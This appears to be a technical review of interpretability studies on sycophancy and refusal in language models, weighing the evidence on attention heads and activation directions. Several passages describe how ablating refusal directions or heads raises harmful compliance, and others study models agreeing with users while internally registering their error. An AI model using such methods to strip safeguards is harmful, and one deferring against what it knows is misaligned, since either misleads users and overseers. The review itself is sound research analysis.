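The control works well for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B but poorly for Mistral-7B, where norm-matched heads produce about two thirds of the effect. It matches heads by the size of their weights, not by how much their output changes between the two sets of prompts. The shared heads had the largest such changes, so other heads with equally large changes might have the same effect.

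The negative value for Qwen3-8B is harder to reconcile with the claim. Silencing the shared heads lowered its sycophancy by 61 percentage points. If the heads signal that a statement is wrong, and this signal leads the model to disagree, removing them should never make the model disagree more. Pandey suggests that the sign depends on the model's starting balance between agreeing and disagreeing, but a claim that allows either sign is much harder to refute.

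Pandey concludes from the preserved accuracy that the heads control deference, not knowledge. But the heads were selected partly because they respond to false statements that no user asserts. If the model judges those statements equally well without the heads, then the heads are not necessary for one of the two tasks that supposedly share them. Other heads may take over, as backup heads do, or the shared heads may carry something other than the judgment.

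One possible explanation is a tendency to answer "no". In Pandey's sycophancy prompts, a wrong claim calls for "no" and a right one for "yes", and the true-or-false task pairs answers with claims in a similar way. Multiplying the shared direction by the unembedding matrix gives words such as "none" and "neither" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. Asking "Am I wrong?" would separate the two explanations, because a false claim would then call for "yes". Knowing how often the silenced model agrees with users who are right would also help, but Pandey does not report this.

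Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same, but at 50%. Guessing would give that score on equal numbers of true and false statements, so the accuracy had no room to fall. Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.5%, provides better support.

Pandey also removed all attention heads and restored the shared ones in order of importance. With one head restored, Phi-4 agreed with wrong users 41% of the time, up from 1% in the intact model. With two restored, Gemma-2-2B did so 58% of the time, up from 32%. Pandey counts this as evidence that the heads are sufficient for sycophancy. However, a signal that the user is wrong can't explain why agreement rises both when the heads are removed and when only they remain. A model with one or two working heads can hardly relate the question to the proposed answer, and probably agrees for some other reason.

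### Whether the model registers the error when it agrees

To show that a model detects a user's error and agrees anyway, researchers have to find the error signal in the cases where the model agrees. The average over prompts where the user is wrong does not isolate these cases, because Gemma-2-2B disagreed with the user in most of them.

Pandey separates cases where Gemma-2-2B disagreed from cases where it agreed in a layer-by-layer analysis that applies the unembedding to intermediate activations. The gap in log-odds between the two peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and shrank to 8.9 by the final layer. Pandey reads the late shrinkage as an override, in line with *When Truth Is Overridden*, an earlier study that found a late shift in output preference. But the gap in the middle layers should have been small if the model had registered the error equally in both kinds of case, so the large gap suggests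 that the error signal was already weaker when the model went on to agree. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the last layer, so this method shows no override there.

The best evidence for the title's claim comes from Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong user in the held-out set. A linear probe trained on its activations to tell wrong users from right ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 (0.5 is chance). The activations evidently distinguish true from false even when the model agrees with a wrong user.

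### The opinion direction

The directions for opinions and factual correctness have a cosine below 0.14 in magnitude, and Pandey calls them orthogonal. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.021 in magnitude. The 0.14 bound is nearly seven times that value. For the 70-billion-parameter Llamas, which have 8,192 dimensions, it is nearly thirteen times the chance value. Compared with chance, a cosine just under 0.14 would show that the two directions are related.

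Chance can produce much larger cosines once we account for how activations vary. Pandey ran a permutation test that recomputed the cosine between the sycophancy and factual-lying directions 500 times. In Gemma-2-2B, the 95th percentile was 0.50, which we would expect from random vectors in only 10 to 15 dimensions. If the same applies to opinions, a cosine of 0.14 is unremarkable, and we can say at most that the two directions are unrelated. The link between sycophancy and factual lying also looks weaker by this standard. Their cosine is 0.664 in Gemma-2-2B, well above the threshold, but 0.437 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the threshold is 0.38.

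The claim that the same heads write both directions needs a similar correction. Pandey reports that sycophancy, factual lying and opinion share heads at 51 to 1,755 times chance. The 51-fold figure is for Gemma-2-2B and corresponds to four shared heads. Sycophancy and factual lying already have 13 heads in common, and a random list of 15 heads would include about 0.9 of them, so four is only about 4.3 times the expected number. This is again within the range for unrelated tasks. The overlap is much larger in Qwen3-8B (23 of 25 shared heads) and Llama-3.3-70B (29 of 51).

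Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks had small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. It lowered the rate by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B but slightly raised the logit difference in Gemma-2-2B, so Pandey claims no consistent role for these heads. If the same heads do carry both behaviours in separate directions, removing the opinion direction from their outputs should change agreement with opinions but not factual sycophancy. Removing the factual direction should do the reverse, but nobody has reported testing these predictions.

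### Removal at 70 billion parameters

In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes this result to redundancy and treats mean ablation as informative in models of up to 7 billion parameters but not at 70 billion. Under this interpretation, the absence of a large effect does not count against the claim, even though a large effect would have supported it.

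The claim of sufficiency would have failed if copying the shared heads' writes from a clean run had done no better than copying those of random heads. It did better, but only by a small margin, restoring about 13% of the gap in both 70-billion-parameter models. The shared heads therefore contribute, but they are sufficient only in a weak sense. Pandey also cites projection ablation, which raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, but this result supports a claim about S, not H.

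The results for Llama-3.3-70B also cast doubt on redundancy. Zeroing its shared heads moved the logit difference by 4.60, as the table above shows, whereas mean ablation raised the sycophancy rate by only 3 points. If other components could replace the heads, they should compensate for zeroing too. The model may instead depend more on the heads' average output, which zeroing removes and mean ablation keeps, than on how that output changes when the user is wrong. The two results use different measures, so a simple check would be to repeat both ablations and measure the logit difference each time.

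The search for backup heads described earlier can also test the redundancy explanation. If removing the shared heads and their candidate backups together has no greater effect than the sum of the separate removals, the explanation fails. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found the same asymmetry for subspaces. Adding eight directions to neutral activations reproduced up to 98% of one kind of sycophancy, while removing them changed behaviour by less than 7%. The study then checked whether a probe could still detect each kind of sycophancy in the rest of the activation. For the most concentrated kind, the probe found only 29% of cases, which leaves less redundancy to explain the small effect of removal.

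### What changed between Llama 3.1 and 3.3

Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but went through a later round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads shared with factual lying | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Sycophancy after projecting out the direction | 49.5% | 30.5% |

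Projection ablation has a larger effect on the newer model regardless of the scale used. In log-odds, the rise is 0.43 for the older model and 2.49 for the newer one. Pandey concludes that training masked the circuit without removing it. The numbers fit a simpler reading, in which the new training taught the model to act on a signal it already had. By Pandey's account, the circuit detects errors, so we would not expect training against sycophancy to remove it, and a model that relies on it more should correct users more often.

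In a smaller experiment, Pandey trained two models on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on cases where the user was wrong or right still separated false statements from true ones almost as well as before, with AUROC falling by at most 0.026. A control run with shuffled preferences barely changed the AUROC. This is good evidence that the training left the signal in place, but it doesn't show that the signal caused the sycophancy or that the models would become sycophantic again.

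### Rival accounts

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, study a different kind of sycophancy and also locate it in a small set of heads. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to separate dialogues in which the model dropped its answer from those in which it kept it, then pushed activations along the probe directions. The table gives the share of correct answers that the model abandoned.

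| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in middle-layer heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The effect in Llama is large. The effect in Gemma may be noise, since the percentages are consistent with a fall from 35 of 86 answers to 31 of 90. Steering also shows only that intervening on these heads can change the behaviour, not that the heads normally produce it.

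When Genadi and colleagues compared these heads with heads that separate true from false answers, only 32% of the top 32 heads overlapped, and the directions had an average cosine of −0.22. They conclude that truthfulness and resistance to pressure are distinct mechanisms. Pandey attributes the low overlap to differences in prompt format and says the new study avoids them by using identical templates for both tasks. But the templates for sycophancy and factual lying plainly differ, as Pandey says elsewhere in the preprint. More likely, the results differ because the studies measured different things. Pandey compared cases where the user was wrong with cases where the user was right, which isolates error detection. Genadi and colleagues compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm, which isolates its response to pressure, so both results could be correct.

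*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) also studied giving in, with stricter controls. Aamir and Bin Adil compared replies to the same question under different kinds of pushback, fixed their thresholds in advance, and read the activations before the model began its reply. They required the direction to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions not used to compute it. None of the five models below 7 billion parameters met this threshold, while Qwen2.5-7B (0.778), Qwen2.5-14B (0.720) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.710) did.

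With the direction projected out, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 13.0% of its correct answers, down from 17.8%, a drop of 4.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). The same intervention had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that a direction matters causally only if it exceeds the threshold by a wide margin, but this rests on three models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing a direction that had failed the test lowered the rate by 2.1 points, but the interval includes 4.8, so this control does not rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil did not remove random directions from Qwen2.5-7B.

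Aamir and Bin Adil found no signal in individual heads beyond what the residual stream would predict. This null result is uncertain because their preregistered criterion for heads had two thresholds, and they recommend dropping one because it rejects real signals. Without it, the three largest models pass, with twelve heads above the corrected threshold in Qwen2.5-7B. But 57% of that model's first-layer heads exceeded their individual thresholds, although heads that early can't encode whether the model is about to give in. They were probably responding to the wording of the pushback, which always differed between the replies being compared. Aamir and Bin Adil say their data cannot settle the disagreement with Genadi and colleagues.

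Attention heads may be the wrong place to look. *Belief Without Justification* (Noël) reports that sycophancy depends on the leading singular directions of a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the exception being Mistral-7B-v0.3. Shrinking these directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts. A companion abstract, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël), adds that the method finds the layer from the weights alone and that strong compression also harms other abilities. The measure there is a forced choice. If there are two options, a model so damaged that it guesses would still score 50%, so general damage could explain some of the smaller reductions but not one of 77 points. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) also targets MLP layers, by selecting individual neurons for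 correction.

MLP layers take the output of attention heads as input, so locating a behaviour in an MLP does not rule out a role for heads. But in Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey found that removing the MLP in layer 78 changed the logit difference by 4.70 but hardly changed what the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction. At least part of the behaviour in that model therefore bypasses those heads.

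In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) argue that sycophancy is too broad a category. They computed separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers, 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of them stayed below 0.2 across all layers.

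The divergence does not require two agreement mechanisms. Suppose that the model has one direction a for agreement and a perpendicular direction f for falsehood. Agreeing with a false claim then gives a + f and agreeing with a true one a − f, and their cosine is

(|a|² − |f|²) / (|a|² + |f|²).

This is 0.99 when f is 7% as long as a, 0.6 when f is half as long, and 0.07 when f is 93% as long. An error signal that grows through the middle layers, as Pandey describes, would produce the observed pattern.

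The steering experiment also doesn't rule out a single agreement feature. The unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so strengthening a general tendency to agree could raise agreement only with false claims, and weakening it could lower agreement only with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered in these directions and took the selective effects as evidence of separate mechanisms. Their evidence that praise is separate doesn't have this problem.

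### An experiment that could decide

Researchers would need to measure the same behaviour before comparing locations. Llama-3.1-8B is a good choice, since Pandey, Aamir and Bin Adil, and Vennemeyer and colleagues all studied it. The prompts should vary whether the user is right and whether the question is "Am I correct?" or "Am I wrong?" The analysis should separate replies that give in from those that hold firm. All tests should use held-out questions.

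The most informative interventions are to remove the error direction from the shared heads' writes only, to shrink the MLP directions, and to do both. The accounts predict different effects on the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong user:

| Account | Error direction removed from the heads | MLP directions shrunk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads signal the error, and the MLP separately favours agreement | Up | Down | The sum of the two changes |
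| The MLP suppresses the heads' error signal | Up | Down | The same as removing the error direction alone |
| Other components signal the error | No change | Down | The same as shrinking the MLP directions alone |

Each intervention needs controls that delete an equally large part of the heads' writes or of the MLP matrix. If agreement with users who are right changes by the same amount and in the same direction as agreement with users who are wrong, the intervention has altered a general tendency to say yes. Repeating the removals on the heads chosen by Genadi and colleagues' method would show whether resistance to pressure uses separate heads. A test for separate mechanisms of agreement would start from prompts on which the model agrees with true claims about half the time and with false claims about half the time, so that both rates can rise or fall.

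## Refusal: one direction, several dimensions, many heads

Research on sycophancy has produced several competing sets of heads and directions, whereas research on refusal began with one direction that had a large effect in many models. Researchers only later studied which heads write along that direction, so the evidence for the subspace is much stronger than the evidence for the heads.

### A single direction

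In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that one direction controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at several token positions. They then chose the candidate that changed refusal most on separate validation requests while changing other behaviour least. Projecting out this direction lowered the refusal rate on 100 new harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless ones.

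This is good evidence that the direction matters, but not that it is the only one that does, since the search kept a single candidate per model. In Llama-2 7B, the effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). With the direction removed, the model complied with 79.9% of a benchmark's harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. Something besides this direction evidently keeps Llama-2 refusing when the system prompt is present.

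### Cones and representational independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, learned directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions that raise the probability of refusal when added and lower it when removed, and whose removal leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. The last condition reduced side effects on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 51.4. Over seven models, the learned directions reduced this side effect by 40% on average, so the difference-in-means direction had included more than refusal.

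They then searched for sets of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

controls refusal. Such a set of vectors is a cone. It is smaller than the subspace that the same vectors span, because it excludes combinations such as b₁ − b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension grew, especially in small models.

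If only the direction in the middle of the cone mattered, removing an edge direction should do little, unless later layers magnify a small loss. In five dimensions, the central direction has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of the five edges, so removing an edge direction from a vector that points along the centre leaves 80% of its central component. The effect also tends to weaken first at the edges, so the directions in a cone are probably not all equally important.

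Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so a cone with perpendicular edges does not imply separate mechanisms. To measure this effect, Wollschläger and colleagues learned a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They removed one direction and tracked the cosine between the other and the residual stream, layer by layer, on 128 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

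They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer l,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, r) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after removing v, r),

and the same holds with r and v exchanged. After adding a penalty for violating this condition, they still found several directions whose removal affected refusal more than removing random vectors did. Each further direction had a smaller effect by itself. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together increased the effect, which exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction once they removed at least four. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that those directions reflect one mechanism at several depths.

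Two directions can be represented independently without contributing independently to refusal, because a later neuron may respond only when both are present. Ruling this out requires measuring their interaction in the four-condition design, with refusal as the outcome. Learned directions may also work through routes the model never uses on real inputs, as in the dispute over dormant pathways. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by optimising text that suppressed one of the independent directions. With this text, the model complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as many as after removing the direction. But the optimisation also rewarded compliant replies directly, so the text may have worked in other ways too.

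### Harmfulness and refusal

In the 2024 study, adding the refusal direction to Gemma 7B made the model decline to list the health benefits of yoga and say that yoga could be dangerous. A direction that represented only the decision to refuse would not need to make yoga seem dangerous. The direction came from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could represent the judgement that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse, or both.

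Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal are distinct. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, summarise that work as showing that models encode the two separately, at different token positions. If so, whether S represents harmfulness or refusal depends partly on the position at which a researcher computes the difference in means, and the heads that write one may not write the other.

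In their own experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Khindkar and Povarova compared two kinds of refused prompt, harmful requests and questions about the model's system prompt. Removing 250 learned features aligned with harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of system-prompt questions at 100%. Removing 250 features aligned with system-prompt questions lowered refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. One would expect this pattern if each kind of refusal had its own subspace, but each figure comes from only 10 to 20 prompts.

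Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-request direction to system-prompt questions. The model kept refusing but gave different reasons. Phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size. In the opposite experiment, phrases about being a language model rose from 0.21 to 2.75. They call the first effect about ten times as large, but the increases are 7.8 and 2.5, so the first is about three times as large. Relative to the starting rates, the second increase is larger.

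A better way to separate refusal from harmfulness is to study refusals of harmless requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four similar prompts. The prompts in one set ask for the phone numbers of a character in an invented novel, a private individual in the user's building, the Library of Congress, and the building's management office. The model should refuse the first because no such number exists and the second because it is private, and answer the other two.

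Subtracting each answerable prompt from its refused partner gives one direction for refusals based on knowledge and another for refusals based on safety. In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The shared part is very unlikely to be harmfulness, because the knowledge-based refusals are of harmless requests, such as one for a fictional character's phone number. In a fine-tuned Llama model, the shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "sure" and "certainly".

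Son and colleagues define the common direction as the one halfway between the two refusal directions. They report that each refusal direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along it and a type-specific remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures add no information beyond the cosine between the two directions, because for any two unit vectors with cosine q, the components are √((1 + q)/2) and √((1 − q)/2). Even perpendicular directions would each have a component of 0.71 along their common direction. The two remainders are also exact opposites, so the "knowledge-specific" and "safety-specific" directions lie on the same line. Together, the two kinds of refusal therefore span two dimensions at a given layer rather than three.

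### How much a head writes along a refusal direction

As with any difference in means, a head's contribution to a refusal direction is the dot product of that direction with the change in the head's write. Son and colleagues average it over their matched pairs:

score(h) = average of (h_refused − h_answered) · d̂,

where d̂ has length one. The score is positive if the head pushes the stream further towards refusal on prompts that the model refuses.

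Other studies use different scores. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, take the absolute value of the dot product on harmful prompts alone. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, keep the sign but use the weights of a linear probe as the direction. The choice matters, as three invented heads show for d̂ = (0.8, 0.6):

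| Head | Write, refused prompt | Write, answered prompt | Difference | Absolute value | Signed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | (−4, −2) | (0, 0) | −4.4 | 4.4 | −4.4 |

Head A ranks first only on the difference score. Head B outranks it in the last two columns, although B writes the same vector on every prompt and so carries no information about which requests to refuse. Head C has the highest absolute value, although it works against refusal.

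In each of three fine-tuned models, Son and colleagues removed the five heads that contributed most to the common direction. This reduced the residual stream's projection onto that direction more than removing random heads did (20 random draws). Copying the five heads' outputs into answerable prompts raised the projection more than copying those of random heads. They conclude that the heads are consistently associated with the direction, but that these results alone do not establish a complete causal circuit.

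Their caution is justified, because they chose the heads by projection and then measured projection. Removing a head deletes its contribution, so removing the five top-scoring heads should change the projection more than removing random ones, unless later layers make up the loss. The experiment therefore shows that later layers do not fully compensate. Because it did not measure the refusal rate, we cannot tell from it whether the model refuses less without these heads or more with them.

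### How concentrated the heads are

The heads that contribute most to a refusal direction are in different layers in different models. In the Llama and Qwen models that Son and colleagues studied, the top five are in the last fifth of the layers. In their Gemma model, the top five are spread between 12% and 60% of the way through. Huang and colleagues found that the heads they identified in four other models were mainly in the middle and upper layers, and contrasted this with an earlier study that found safety-related heads mainly in early layers. Both findings could be right, because a projection score counts only heads that write along the direction. It can miss an early head that detects something about the request and passes that information to the heads that write along the direction.

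Huang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on a small subset of heads, because removing a moderate number of heads, such as 50 of Llama-3's 1,024, substantially raised the share of harmful replies. But they chose the heads separately for each prompt, so the result does not concern one fixed head set H, even though some heads ranked highly on every prompt. Removing more heads also did general damage. In one Qwen model, the share of replies saying that the model was not sure what the user meant rose from zero with 50 heads removed to 46% with 200. The main results compare the model after removal with the intact model, not with one missing randomly chosen heads.

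Some heads work against refusal. Yin and colleagues studied models that reason at length before answering. In several with weak safety training, their probe's refusal score stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last tokens before the answer. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score at that point, and removing 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. This change in behaviour is stronger evidence than a change in projection. What signal the heads suppress is less clear, because Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones, so it may detect harmfulness as well as refusal.

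"A few heads" means five in one study, 50 in another and 3% of the model in a third, and each study scores heads differently. A more comparable measure would be the number of heads that together contribute half of the total projection from all heads, since the difference scores add up.

### Training more heads to refuse

Training may also determine how many heads refusal depends on. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their four models to spread refusal across more heads. They trained the models on replies to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half of the heads in every layer, but left all heads on for ordinary instructions. A model trained this way cannot rely on any particular head to refuse, so we expect its heads to back one another up.

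After training, the share of harmful replies rose much more slowly as the researchers removed more heads. Four types of adversarial prompt that had succeeded 38–100% of the time against the original models succeeded at most 2% of the time against three of the trained models, and up to 21% against the fourth, Qwen2-7B. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, and the models did not refuse many more harmless requests.

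This is a substantial improvement, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from spreading refusal over more heads, because the main comparison is with the original models, which did not receive the extra safety training. Repeating the fine-tuning with all heads on would isolate the effect of switching them off. Harmful replies may rise more slowly because refusal depends on more heads, or because projection has become worse at identifying the heads that matter. Ranking the heads again by the effect of removing them would help to distinguish these explanations.

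### Refusal without attention heads

State-space models offer a direct test of whether a refusal direction needs attention heads. Instead of using attention, they carry information forward in a state that each new token updates, but their layers still add outputs to a residual stream. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction from the layer outputs of the state-space model Falcon-Mamba-7B. Removing it raised the share of harmful replies from 10.5% to 41.5%.

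They also rotated the refusal direction of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, into the activation spaces of other models. The table gives the share of harmful replies before and after removing the rotated direction. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model without attention, and Zamba2 combines attention with Mamba-type state-space layers.

| Model and place of removal | Intact | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
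|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the architectures share one representation of refusal. The rotation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they fitted it on harmful and harmless prompts. A rotation fitted this way would tend to map one model's harmful-minus-harmless difference onto the other's even if the models had little else in common. However, it also transferred to harm categories they had left out of the fitting, which partly answers the objection. The rotation hardly matters for the question of attention heads, since Falcon-Mamba's own direction had nearly the same effect.

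A refusal direction can therefore exist and influence behaviour in a model with no attention heads. Heads may still matter in transformers, where they may play the role that the running state plays in models without attention. Zamba2 is more informative because it has both attention and a running state, and removing the direction from its Mamba outputs had a far larger effect than removing it from its attention outputs. But Zamba2 uses attention only at intervals, so the attention intervention acts in fewer places. The RWKV-6 result is less specific to the refusal direction, since removing a random direction produced more than half of the increase.

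Results from Falcon-Mamba also support the distinction between detecting harm and refusing. A linear probe could read harmfulness almost perfectly from the step size, which determines how much each token changes the running state, but holding the step size constant left refusal unchanged.

Bosco and Srinivasan's results also bear on how to compute S. In Mistral-7B, they used a prompt-based attack that succeeded 98% of the time and tried to restore refusal by adding a direction. A direction computed from the attention outputs lowered the success rate to 15% when added to those outputs and to 23% when added to the residual stream, a difference within the margin of error. A direction computed from the accumulated stream lowered the rate only to 48%. The source of the direction therefore mattered more than where they added it. MLP outputs gave an equally usable direction, so the advantage is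 not particular to attention.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which directions computed from the stream worked in 13 models. The strength of the intervention may partly explain the difference. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, stream directions could work at low strengths but made the text incoherent at higher ones. In one test on Falcon-Mamba, only about a tenth of such replies were coherent, and the automatic judge counted the incoherent text as compliance.

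### What has been tested together

The evidence on refusal covers both halves of a joint claim, but mostly in separate experiments:

| Study | Outcome measured when heads change | Outcome measured when the subspace changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | – | Refusals and harmful replies |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | – | Refusals and harmful replies |
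| Khindkar and Povarova | – | Refusals and their wording |
| Son and colleagues | Projection onto the direction | Refusals |
| Huang and colleagues | Harmful replies | – |
| Yin and colleagues | Probe score and harmful replies | – |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | – | Harmful replies, by type of layer output |

Son and colleagues come closest to linking named heads to a direction and the direction to behaviour. Their five heads raise the projection onto the direction, and adding refusal directions to the residual stream generally raises the refusal rate. These findings don't establish that the heads cause refusals through the direction, because the heads' effect on the projection may be too small. For example, the heads might move the stream 2 units along the direction when refusal begins only after 10.

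Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment on Zamba2 comes closest to a joint test, because it removes a direction from the outputs of one kind of component and measures behaviour. However, it treats all attention heads as one group, and removing the direction from that group's outputs had little effect.

Researchers could use the matched prompts from Son and colleagues to test individual heads. They would run an answerable prompt and copy in the part of its refused partner's activations that lies along the common direction. They would copy from the named heads, from all other components, or from both, and measure the refusal rate in each case. If the named heads carry the behaviour, copying from them alone should produce nearly as many refusals as copying from both.
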